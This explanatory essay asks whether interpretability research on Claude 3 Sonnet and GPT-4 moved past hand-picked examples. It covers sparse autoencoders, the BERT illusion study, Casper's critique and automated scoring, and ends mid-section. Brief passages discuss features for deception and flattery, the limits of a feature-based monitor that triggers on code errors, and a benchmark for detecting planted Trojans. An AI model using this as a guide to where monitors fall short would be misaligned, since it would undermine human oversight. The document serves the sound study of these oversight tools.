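# Did interpretability of frontier AI models escape reliance on hand-picked examples?

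## The charge of hand-picked examples and what would answer it

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, which is a very large collection of numbers that training adjusts until the network performs a task. Nobody writes the network's rules by hand, and reading the numbers one by one explains almost nothing. Mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious part of the field, looks for internal parts with recognisable meanings and for the steps by which those parts produce an answer. Much of the motive is safety, because ordinary tests cover only the situations people thought to include, and a model can pass them and still have a serious flaw.

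For years interpretability researchers worked mostly on small networks, and their papers showed a handful of internal parts whose meaning was clear. Critics objected that the researchers had picked those parts because they looked good. From 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies that make Claude and ChatGPT, applied the same methods to large commercial models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Applying the methods to larger models does not by itself show that the results no longer depend on hand-picked examples.

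### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A network processes its input in layers of units called neurons, and each neuron takes a value, its activation, for any given input. The obvious way to find out what a neuron does is to run many inputs through the network and look at the ones that activate it most. Sometimes this works very well. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found families of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves, with each neuron in a family responding to a different orientation. They gave seven arguments for this interpretation, one of which was that a replacement circuit with weights they set by hand behaved in much the same way.

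The same network also has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and his co-authors called such neurons polysemantic and found no hidden property that the three things share. Polysemantic neurons also make connections harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes one that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

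The usual explanation is called superposition. Suppose that a model represents each concept as a direction in its activations, called a feature, which is a weighted combination of many neurons. A layer with *d* neurons has room for only *d* directions at right angles, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. The model can therefore store far more features than it has neurons, though overlapping features interfere when they are active together. This interference does little harm if they are seldom active together. For example, one layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, and the next layer spreads the car signal over neurons that mostly detect dogs, which rarely appear in the same picture as cars.

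*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) produced superposition in tiny artificial networks. Its authors expected superposition to carry over to real models, but were much less sure that their findings about geometry and learning dynamics would. Superposition is still a hypothesis, and the recent review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as one.

If only a few features are active on any one input, there is a way to look for them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) sets out the idea: search for a set of directions such that a few of them, added together in the right amounts, rebuild any activation the model produces. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns such a set. It takes the list of activations *x* and rebuilds it as

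*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

where *b* is a constant, each *d* is a learned direction and each *f* is the strength of that feature on this input. In the standard version, training penalises the gap between *x* and its reconstruction, and it also penalises the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. What remains for any one sentence is a short list of active features out of a long dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, did this at Anthropic with a one-layer transformer, a miniature of the architecture behind today's language models. They broke a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, according to Anthropic's own abstract.

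Training produces directions, or features, without labels, so a researcher or another language model has to label each one by reading the texts on which it is strongest. The researchers also fix the size of the dictionary in advance, and the reconstruction is never exact, so the features always miss some of the model's activity. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, many features have a much more unified meaning than neurons do, and some demonstrably influence what the model does. Critics wanted to know how many features have such a unified meaning.

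### Two complaints, and only one of them about size

Critics of this work made two complaints that are easily confused. The first was that its successes came from small networks or simple tasks and might not carry over to the models people use. The second was that the papers, whatever network they studied, showed the neurons, features or circuits that made sense and left out the rest.

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) explained why his team was starting small. He said it was concentrating on superposition because later work would need that foundation, and that scaling was a challenge still to come. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* is largely a reply to sceptics, but it also urges researchers to analyse problems that matter instead of toy problems that show off a method.

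A clear feature in a frontier model, meaning a model at or near the leading capability of its time, largely answers the complaint about size, because it shows that such features occur in large models too. It does not answer the complaint about selection, which a large dictionary arguably makes more pressing. If one feature in a hundred has a clean meaning, a dictionary of 4,000 features contains 40 good examples and a dictionary of a million contains 10,000, enough to fill any paper with striking cases, even though the success rate is still 1%.

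### Where the charge came from

The best-known early warning comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of a Google language model by Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues. They ran 164,246 questions from the website Quora through the model and looked at the ones that most strongly activated neuron 221 in its last layer. The top questions asked what particular songs mean. On 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the same neuron activated most strongly on sentences that open with a date and report an event. On sentences from novels, the top examples described people taking things out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase. Someone who looked at only one of these collections could have labeled the neuron confidently, but the three labels would have been unrelated.

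The team then checked whether neuron 221 was unusual. They picked 25 neurons at random, generated 33 random directions in the model's activations, and assembled 29 sets of ten random sentences as a baseline. Two annotators read the ten sentences that most activated each neuron or direction, along with the random sets, without knowing which sets were the baseline. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons and 82% of the random directions, compared with 14% of the baseline sets. Across four collections of text, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average.

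Random directions looked as meaningful as real neurons, so a clear theme among a unit's top ten examples is weak evidence that the model uses the unit for that theme. Bolukbasi's team attributed the effect mainly to the way BERT places similar sentences close together. The extreme end of almost any direction lands in some cluster of related sentences, and which cluster depends on the text supplied. They also attributed it to the annotators, who varied considerably in how readily they saw patterns.

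The sample was small, with five to eight neurons per text collection, all from the last layer of one model. The study also found some directions that kept the same association with particular words in all four collections, so it does not show that BERT's internals lack meaning. The neurons were picked at random, so the illusion came from the choice of text and not from hand-picking neurons. A representative sample of features can still mislead if every interpretation rests on one convenient dataset.

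A year later, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) reviewed over 300 works on the insides of neural networks in *Toward Transparent AI* and called cherry-picking in the field "harmful and pervasive". They wrote that many papers show individual successes, often in toy models, and that some methods work well on only a fraction of cases. In their view, this leads readers to overestimate the methods and pushes the field towards techniques that can explain only simple processes, since those are the ones that yield good pictures.

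Räuker and colleagues recommended that researchers test a method on tasks drawn at random or chosen to make the method fail, and state openly when it succeeds only in limited cases. Elsewhere in the same discussion, they called for techniques that scale to large models. They treated hand-picked examples and poor scaling as separate problems, which the later debate did not always do.

Stephen Casper, a co-author of the survey and then a doctoral student at MIT, took the argument to a wider audience in 2023 with a series of blog posts, the "Engineer's Interpretability Sequence". He applied it to the mechanistic work popular among AI safety researchers, including the line that began with *Zoom In*, and held that a tool has to help somebody do something with a network. In an interview with Filan (2023), he discussed the posts and a benchmark he had helped to build, which tests whether interpretability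 tools can find "Trojan horses", hidden faults that researchers plant in a network. Such a test leaves little room for choosing flattering cases, because the right answer is known before anyone runs the tool. Casper renewed the charge in 2024 against Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet.

### What a selected example can prove

Researchers can prove an existence claim, such as "a network can contain a curve detector", by finding one example and ruling out other explanations. It doesn't matter how many other neurons they looked at first. To support a claim about frequency, such as "most neurons are understandable" or "this method usually works", they also need to count the failures.

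If a team tries to explain how a model answers 40 prompts, gets a convincing explanation for 10, and publishes only those 10, readers can't tell how often the method works. All 10 explanations may be sound, but they show only that it sometimes works. Reporting all 40 attempts would give readers a success rate of 25% for those prompts. That rate would apply to a larger pool, such as the questions users send in a week, only if the team had drawn the 40 prompts from it at random. Even then it would be a rough estimate, since 10 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 40%. Anthropic later published a success rate of this kind, about a quarter, for its diagrams of Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation on single prompts.

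The timing of the choice matters as much as the count. If the team had named its ten prompts before running the method, it should have expected two or three successes. It got ten out of ten because it chose them afterwards. Choosing beforehand protects against this, but not completely, since a team can favour prompts it expects to be easy.

Ordinary words can also imply claims about frequency. Olah and colleagues wrote that thousands of hours of studying neurons had led them to believe that "the typical case" is an understandable neuron, or failing that some other understandable direction. The curve detectors are about as strong an existence proof as the field has, but "typical" is a claim about all the neurons, and the essay supports it with experience rather than a count. Olah and colleagues did acknowledge that their evidence for a further claim, that different networks develop the same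 features, was anecdotal.

The most considered defence of selected examples comes from Olah and Jermyn's *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. They argue that researchers in a young science do not yet know which hypotheses to test, so they learn more from looking closely than from averages. A number is useful only if it tracks the property people care about, and in interpretability nobody can assume that it does. As evidence, they describe how summary statistics misled their own team by making one variant of the sparse-autoencoder technique look promising. The team discovered this only after reading the features.

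They propose deciding which observations to trust by looking for a "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that neither chance nor the measuring instrument could have produced it. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells under the microscope meet that standard, and would meet it even if he had first looked at hundreds of dull things and never mentioned them.

This seems right as a defence of existence proofs. Hooke's case does not extend to frequency, because a drawing of cells in one specimen does not show how many specimens have them. An auditor who wants to know whether a particular model hides a particular flaw also cannot choose an easy specimen. Olah and Jermyn accept that a striking pattern counts only after researchers have ruled out every other source for it. They warn that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative work, and give the example of saliency maps, which are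 meant to show which parts of a picture influenced a network but often mostly reproduce the picture. The BERT neurons are another example, since their themes were real but came largely from the text, and researchers needed random directions and a second dataset to find that out.

### Four questions for each case

The disputes over Claude, GPT-4 and the models that followed turn on four pieces of information, which papers supply to very different degrees.

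1. How did the researchers choose the examples? They may have picked them after seeing the results, fixed them in advance, or let an outsider choose.
2. What was the denominator? This is the number of features, prompts or neurons tried, failures included. Without it a reader can accept an existence proof and nothing stronger.
3. What did the researchers draw at random? A random sample of features describes the whole dictionary in a way that a showcase cannot, provided that the test of each feature is sound. Random prompts do the same for prompts, and a paper can easily have one and lack the other.
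4. What was the control? The most useful one here is a random control, the same analysis run on something without learned structure. In the BERT study 80% looked like a high score until the random directions reached 82%. Räuker and colleagues also recommend comparing a method with simpler ones and searching for cases in which an explanation fails.

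## Claude 3 Sonnet: showcased features and randomly drawn ones

On 21 May 2024 Anthropic reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) that sparse autoencoders could find clear features in a commercial model. The team studied the exact version of Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized model, that was then in production. Eight months earlier the team had published features from a one-layer transformer, and a major worry at the time was that the method would not scale. The new results largely removed that worry, but they give much less evidence about what share of the features make sense.

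### Three dictionaries from one layer

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or part of a word), and every layer reads this list and adds to it. The team recorded the residual stream halfway through Sonnet, partly because it is smaller than the layers of neurons and so takes less computation to study, and partly because they expected the middle of the model to hold interesting, abstract concepts. They trained three dictionaries of different sizes on the recordings.

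| Dictionary | Features | Dead features | Working features (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

About two thirds of the features in the largest dictionary are dead, meaning they stayed inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. The share of its features that make sense therefore depends on whether the dead ones are counted in the total.

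On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the features together captured at least 65% of the variance in the recorded activations. Even perfect labels for every feature would therefore leave up to 35% of the variance unexplained. The team thought it was probably "orders of magnitude short" of finding every feature in that one layer. Finding all of them in every layer with the methods of the time would have taken far more computing than training Sonnet did.

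### How the team found the features it displayed

The evidence begins with four features, which respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. Templeton and colleagues chose them because their meanings were straightforward, which makes automatic rating more reliable, and wrote that these features did not represent the dictionaries as a whole. At this point they aimed only to show that interpretable features exist. They left stronger claims, such as that most features are interpretable, to a later part of the paper.

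Many of the other displayed features came from a targeted search, since nobody can read millions of features. The main method was to give Sonnet a sentence about a concept and see which features were strongest on a particular word. For the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the strongest was the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The next four responded, respectively, to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases containing "Golden Gate", to the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and to famous landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

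Searching with a single sentence often turned up features for punctuation or syntax instead of the concept the researchers wanted, so they used sets of sentences and kept only features that were active on all of them and inactive on contrasting ones. They also looked at the neighbours of features they already liked and ranked features by their estimated effect on the next word. To find a feature for insecure code, they trained a simple classifier on examples of safe and vulnerable programs. Labels written by a language model helped them quickly see what each candidate represented.

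Searches of this kind produced many of the features that drew attention to the paper, including those for deception, flattery, biological weapons and scam emails. A search that starts from a concept can show that the dictionary has a feature for that concept. Calculating how often such searches succeed requires the number of concepts and sentences the researchers tried, including the unsuccessful ones. The paper doesn't report this number, except in some tests on lists of known concepts.

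Some individual cases are still strong. One feature in the 1M dictionary was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme programs, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It was also active on division by zero and on invalid input to a function. When the researchers set the feature to three times its highest observed value, Sonnet reported an error in a program that had none. When they set it far below zero, Sonnet gave the output that a faulty program would have produced without the fault. Olah and Jermyn had this kind of detailed pattern in mind when they defended selected examples. It is hard to explain as chance, but it is evidence about only one of the dictionary's million features.

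### The 0-to-3 rating

To check a label, the team asked how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active, a property they call specificity. Claude 3 Opus, a more capable Anthropic model, read passages on which a feature was active and rated how well the label fitted each of them:

- 0 means that the passage has nothing to do with the label.
- 1 means that it is only vaguely related, or related somewhere away from the active words.
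- 2 means that the active words are loosely related to the label, or that the text near them is related.
- 3 means that the label cleanly fits the active words.

Opus rated how well roughly 1,000 activations of each of the four showcased features matched the feature's label, and the researchers checked some of the ratings by hand. The strongest activations were all rated highly consistent with the labels, and the ratings fell as activations weakened.

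Templeton and colleagues offered several explanations for the decline without choosing among them. A feature's strength may reflect Sonnet's confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example is to that concept. The dictionary may separate concepts imperfectly, or overlapping features may interfere with one another. The labels may also be slightly wrong in ways that show only when the feature is weak. The researchers were not very troubled by this, because the strongest activations have the most influence on what the model does and very weak ones probably mean little.

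The rating covers only passages where the feature is active, so it would miss a feature that is inactive on half the passages about its concept. The team found it hard to measure without bias how consistently a feature is active when its concept appears, and made only a basic check, on one feature. They took the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and in every example they showed, the bridge feature had the highest average activation.

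### How much of the Golden Gate Bridge feature is about the bridge?

When the Golden Gate Bridge feature is most strongly active, the text almost always refers to the bridge. At weaker activations, the feature also responds to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. Within about two weeks of the paper's publication, a critique on a forum for AI safety researchers focused on how much of the feature's activity lies in that weaker range.

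*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, by a researcher whose own team had trained sparse autoencoders, combined two of Anthropic's charts for the "Golden Gate Bridge feature". One showed how often the feature activated at each strength, and the other showed how relevant Opus rated the text at each strength. By the researcher's estimate, the text was about the bridge only at very high activations, which made up less than 10% of the total. The researcher considered the feature's name misleading, since Opus rated the text at the median activation irrelevant to the bridge.

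The 10% figure is an estimate by eye from a graph, so it could be off by a fair amount, but the label would still miss most of the activations if the true figure were 30%. Anthropic displayed text from the 20 strongest inputs and, one click away, a larger random sample. But it drew that sample from evenly spaced bands of activation strength, so strong activations appear much more often in the sample than they do overall.

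A former collaborator of the researcher replied that activations should be weighted by strength rather than simply counted, because removing the weak ones damages the model's predictions less than removing the strong ones. For example, if 100 of the 1,000 activations concerned the bridge and were on average ten times as strong as the other 900, they would be only 10% of the cases but carry about 53% of the feature's total activity. Nobody in the exchange calculated the true weighted share. The former collaborator also accepted that small activations matter, and that a label which fails on them is a problem for anyone tracing how features combine.

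The right measure depends on the use. A developer who wants Sonnet to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge needs only the feature's strong activations, where the label works. When Anthropic forced the feature to ten times its highest observed value, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. This was a real test of the label, because the researchers had interpreted the feature only from texts on which it was active and then intervened where it was not. But the test used a strength that the model does not reach by itself, and the team reported that interesting effects typically required values outside the observed range.

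*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argued that a monitoring system that stopped a model whenever the code-error feature became active would raise too many false alarms, because the feature is active on many things besides errors. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss some real errors. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives no numbers that an operator could use to choose the threshold.

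### What the paper says about random features

The evidence about typical features takes up only a few paragraphs, which compare features with neurons. The residual stream receives the output of every earlier layer of neurons, so a sparse autoencoder might just have rediscovered neurons that researchers could have inspected directly. Templeton and colleagues compared a random subset of features from the 1M dictionary with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of these features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The researchers also looked at what the best-matching neurons respond to for a random set of features, and found almost no resemblance in meaning between the features and the neurons.

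The forum critic thought that 0.3 was strikingly high. In the critic's simulation of random activations, even the best match stayed below 0.02, so the critic concluded that features are far more closely tied to neurons than chance would allow. Both readings can be correct. A correlation of 0.3 means that the neuron accounts for about 9% of the variation in the feature, which is far above chance but far too little for the neuron to substitute for the feature. Real neurons also respond to shared themes in the text, so some correlation is expected between units that have different functions.

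The team then compared the interpretability of features and neurons. They read a random sample of 50 of each by hand, and the neurons seemed significantly less interpretable, typically responding to several unrelated contexts. They also scored 100 random features and 100 random neurons automatically. Claude 3 Opus wrote a description of each unit and used it to predict how active the unit would be on text the model had not yet seen, with more accurate predictions giving a higher score. The features scored significantly higher on average. Random features also did better on the 0-to-3 rating than random neurons from the previous layer.

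The comparison of randomly drawn features and neurons is the paper's most direct answer to the charge of hand-picking, since nobody chose them for seeming interpretable. It shows that the average feature is easier to describe than the average neuron. A sceptic would have expected less after the BERT study, in which random directions looked as meaningful as neurons.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* does not establish how many features are interpretable. It plots the distributions of scores, but its text does not report what share of features meet a given standard, and it gives no figure for the stronger claim it had deferred, that most features are interpretable. A sample of 100 would have been large enough for a useful estimate: if 70 of 100 random features had passed, for example, the true share would probably have been between about 60% and 78%. The text also does not specify which dictionary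 the samples of 50 and 100 came from, which would matter for the 34M dictionary, where nearly two thirds of the features are dead.

Comparing features with neurons also tests them against an existing method, not a random control. The features scored higher, but this doesn't show how well the same procedure would score on a model without learned structure, which other researchers later tested.

### Starting from a list of known concepts

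In one of the paper's tests, the researchers worked in the opposite direction from the showcase, starting with a family of concepts and counting how many had a feature. They put each concept into a short prompt, took the five strongest features on the final token, and had Sonnet describe each one. A human rater then judged whether any description specifically indicated the concept, or some part of it.

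Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked and name tens of streets in many of them. But the team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in the 34M dictionary, so the dictionary evidently lacked features for some of the information the model had learned.

The team repeated the count for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group. The larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts. Each dictionary had an even chance of containing a concept when the concept's frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. For the 34M dictionary, which had about 12 million working features, that frequency is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features.

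These are the most informative numbers in the paper for someone searching a model for a particular flaw. The researchers fixed the list of concepts first and reported the misses, though they chose concepts with one clear name. The result is discouraging, since a dangerous behaviour might well appear in text less often than a London borough. Templeton and colleagues point out that Sonnet can still represent a concept without a dedicated feature by combining several other features. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. An auditor would then have to know which combination to look for.

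*Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* reports a related check on the safety features listed in the original paper's appendix. Of 22 from the 1M dictionary, only seven had a recognisable counterpart among those listed from the 34M dictionary. The critic took this as evidence that the method does not find a consistent set of features, and that whether a dictionary contains a particular safety feature could depend on luck in training.

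The tally is weaker evidence than the borough count because the appendix lists only the features the team had come across. One commenter gave themselves an 80% chance of finding at least some of the missing counterparts if they had access to Anthropic's feature browser. Features can also change form as dictionaries grow. A single San Francisco feature in the 1M dictionary corresponded to two in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M one. Only Anthropic could have settled the matter, since Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary.

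### Casper's forecast and his verdict

On 5 May 2024, Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next sparse-autoencoder paper, each with a probability. Sixteen days later, in *EIS XIII* (scasper, 2024), he judged that the paper had fulfilled the first three and none of the other seven. He had given 99% to the prediction that people would look at the inputs that activate features and judge whether they seemed coherent. He counted the safety-relevant features as a proof of concept for a useful type of task, but he found no evidence that the method could compete with others, for example in finding and removing a harmful behaviour that the model had learned from its training data.

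Casper scored the paper by adding 1 − *p* for each prediction that came true and subtracting *p* for each that did not, where *p* was the probability he had given it. The total was −0.74, and he wrote that the paper had underperformed his expectations. Three predictions came true, and the total equals three minus the sum of his ten probabilities, so those probabilities must have added up to 3.74. He therefore expected between three and four achievements and got three, which is weak evidence of disappointment. All the predictions to which he had given more than 50% came true and none of the others did, which suggests that he had a good idea of what Anthropic would publish.

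His substantive criticism doesn't depend on the score. He wrote that the paper continued a tradition of "illustrative examples, streetlight demos, and cherry-picked proofs of concept". He called such work useful for science and the experiments brilliant, but said they did not show that sparse autoencoders help engineers diagnose or repair a model better than existing methods do. He also objected to sweeping sentences such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", and to the paper's failure to cite the BERT illusion study, since Anthropic's method seemed prone to the same error. He wondered whether "safety washing", meaning work that mainly makes a company look responsible, explained the company's interpretability programme better than practical safety work did.

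Commenters disputed parts of this. One said that learning whether the method works on larger models was important in itself. Another asked whether changing Sonnet's behaviour by forcing features up or down already counted as a practical task. Casper replied that the researchers had not started from a fixed list of changes to make and had not compared their edits with those of other methods.

The paper did contain one small comparison of that sort. For seven features, Templeton and colleagues built a simpler steering direction from the same one or two example prompts they could use to find the feature. The simpler direction worked about as well in two cases, and only the feature had a useful effect in the other five. But they had chosen these seven because steering with the feature had already succeeded, so the comparison can't show which method works more often. They left a rigorous comparison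 to later work.

Casper blamed Anthropic's presentation for a policy memo's exaggerated claim that researchers had already solved the problem of opaque AI models. A commenter called this unfair and quoted Olah, who had told the *New York Times* that many challenges remained but that the scariest one "no longer seems like a roadblock". Casper agreed that this was basically fair but maintained that broad claims contribute to such misunderstandings.

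Casper's list became the basis for a question on the prediction market Manifold, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*. Traders bet on whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten within a year, on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The question closed with the answer "no" in June 2025.

On 1 April 2024, before the paper came out, a group of practitioners posted a spoof of the problem on the Alignment Forum, in which they interpreted a supposedly random selection of features. One responded to events that *The Simpsons* had predicted. Another was active on criticism of criticism of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible. A third made no sense until the researchers turned its activation strengths into Morse code. The spoof is not evidence about Sonnet, but it mocks a recognisable problem,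 which is that researchers who are free to adjust the display until a pattern appears will usually find one. The post ended with a more serious suggestion that researchers find real uses for features to make sure the features mean something.

### What the authors conceded, and the 2026 version

Templeton and colleagues had already conceded several of these points. They wrote that their work showed only that many features seemed plausibly useful for safety, not that any actually were, and that they had no principled way to measure whether a dictionary was good. They also described one of their best-known examples as "somewhat cherry-picked". The prompt asked for the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played, and features for Bryant, California, the Los Angeles Lakers, Los Angeles and capital cities all contributed to the answer, Sacramento. For some other prompts,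 the same analysis mainly found features tied to the words of the prompt or to the model's output and exposed no interesting steps in between. The researchers did not report the share of prompts on which the analysis worked, though Anthropic later did so for its attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, two years after Templeton and colleagues had published it on Anthropic's site. They added an abstract, which they end by acknowledging that their set of features is incomplete and that they lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. The passages on the 0-to-3 rating are unchanged, as are the three sentences that Casper had quoted as overselling the results. The reference list includes an older paper by Bolukbasi on gender bias in word representations but still omits the BERT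 study. Like the original, the 2026 version does not report what share of the features is interpretable.

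## GPT-4: averaging over all features, and the test of random controls

In June 2024, a few weeks after Anthropic published its study of Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI reported a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) displayed few features and put much of their effort into measuring how good a dictionary is. Their measures cover the whole dictionary or a random sample, so nobody has to choose the features.

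An average over all features includes the dull ones and the failures along with the striking ones, so it seems to answer the charge of hand-picking. But summary numbers can mislead, as Olah and Jermyn had warned. In 2025 and 2026, other researchers tested the most popular of these numbers by calculating them for networks and dictionaries with random parts, which often scored nearly as high.

### How OpenAI built the dictionary

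The usual penalty on the sum of the feature strengths has the side effect of shrinking the strengths of the active features. Gao and colleagues instead used TopK, a rule under which the autoencoder keeps the *k* strongest features on each token and sets the others to zero. The researchers therefore choose in advance how many features may be active.

They also kept most features from dying. Each feature started training with the same direction for reading the activations as for rebuilding them, and an extra training term made dead features predict what the active ones missed. Only 7% of the GPT-4 features were dead, against 65% in Anthropic's largest dictionary by the same standard. OpenAI's dictionary had about 15 million working features and Anthropic's had 12 million, although Anthropic's was twice as large in total.

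The team recorded GPT-4's activations five sixths of the way through the model and trained the dictionary on 40 billion tokens. They cut the text into pieces of only 64 tokens, and acknowledged that this may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour to appear. They also lacked the computing power to train the dictionary until it stopped improving. Across a family of models built like GPT-4, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and so more computing power.

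### What OpenAI measured, and on which model

Accurate reconstruction does not show that the features mean anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could rebuild every activation perfectly using one feature for each and still have no structure worth studying. They therefore also used four other measures.

| Measure | What it captures | Model in the published results |
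|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | How well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its real activations | GPT-4 and GPT-2 small |
| Known concepts | Whether some single feature matches each concept on a list | GPT-4 and GPT-2 small |
| Explainability | Whether a simple pattern predicts when a feature is active | GPT-2 small |
| Sparse effects | Whether switching off a feature changes only a few predictions | GPT-2 small |

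GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and is far smaller than GPT-4. The two measures that most directly test whether a typical feature is understandable therefore come from a small model, the kind the critics' objections began with.

The loss test is the hardest to bias by selection because it uses every feature. The researchers replaced GPT-4's activations at the chosen layer with the dictionary's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute would.

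Other groups had reported this test as a percentage, comparing the reconstruction with the damage from setting all the activations to zero. The GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2% on that scale, but Gao and colleagues distrusted the figure because zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that almost any substitute looks good by comparison. For example, a hypothetical model might have a loss (average prediction error) of 2.0, which rises to 12.0 when the layer is zeroed and to 2.18 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction then recovers 9.82 of the 10-point increase, or 98.2%, yet the remaining 0.18 could separate a strong model from a much weaker one.

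For the known-concepts test, the team assembled 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a person is a journalist, and looked for the single feature that best predicted each answer. GPT-4's dictionary improved on these tasks throughout training, although training did not reward this. It also did better than a baseline that used the raw channels, the individual numbers in the residual stream. Like Anthropic's count of London boroughs, this test starts from a list of concepts. Gao and colleagues call it noisy and acknowledge that it depends on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

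The test of explainability measured each explanation's recall and precision. An explanation has high recall if it covers most of the text on which the feature is active, and high precision if the feature is active on most of the text that the explanation covers. A program built the explanations from short word patterns with gaps. The pattern for one GPT-2 feature had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while the pattern for another had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. Such patterns can express only simple features, so a low score may mean that the feature is poor or that the explanation was too crude for it.

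For the last measure, the researchers switched off features one by one and looked at how widely the model's predictions changed. Switching off a feature affected the equivalent of 10 to 14% of the possible next tokens, compared with 60% for switching off a raw channel.

Gao and colleagues wrote that they had "stumbled upon" many interesting features during the project. For GPT-4 they mentioned features that are active on one concept in several languages, or on technical ideas such as algebraic rings, but they did not report how many features they had looked through. Their general impressions are more useful because they describe typical features. Most features in the GPT-2 dictionaries seemed interpretable to them, even on randomly chosen activations. But they listed as a limitation, without giving a percentage, that a large fraction of random activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet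 have a clear single meaning.

### How an automated interpretability score works

Researchers use language models to interpret this many features. OpenAI tried this on neurons in 2023, at great expense. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI put the cost of automatically interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At that price, a team can afford to score every feature in a dictionary instead of only the ones it picks.

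Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical version of the score, with OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini as both writer and judge:

1. Draw 200 features at random from the dictionary, leaving out the dead ones.
2. For each feature, collect up to 15 passages on which it is strongest, and have the writer describe what they share.
3. Assemble 100 test passages, 50 on which the feature is active at various strengths and 50 random ones on which it is inactive.
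4. Give the judge the description and have it predict, for each passage, whether the feature is active.
5. Record the share of correct predictions, and average it over the 200 features.

A judge that guesses will score about 0.5. A high score can still hide a label that is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". Suppose the writer labels it "the word *stop*". All 50 active passages contain the word, and the judge accepts 48 of them. One of the 50 random passages also contains it, so the judge wrongly accepts that one and correctly rejects the other 49. The score is (48 + 49) / 100 = 0.97.

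Swapping the 50 random passages for 50 that contain "stop" in other phrases, such as "bus stop", lowers the score to 48 / 100 = 0.48, because the judge follows the label and accepts them all. The feature and its label are the same, so the earlier high score came from test passages that were too easy. EleutherAI acknowledged that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision, and both EleutherAI and Gao's team expected the problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

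If a team publishes only the mean score, readers also can't tell how many labels failed, even though the team examined the failures. A mean of 0.90 over 200 features could come from 200 fairly good labels, or from 160 perfect ones and 40 that do no better than guessing.

Variants of the score differ in what the judge has to predict. In simulation, the oldest variant, the judge estimates the feature's strength on every token. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some words marked and decides whether the feature is active on those words. EleutherAI found that its scores that need less compute correlated with simulation at 0.61, a reasonable but loose agreement. It also had a model write sentences to fit 300 of the descriptions, and for a significant fraction of them the sentences did not activate the feature.

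### Scores from networks that have learned nothing

If an interpretability score measures what a network has learned, it should be low for a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a paper on the programme of the ICLR 2026 conference. They used models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

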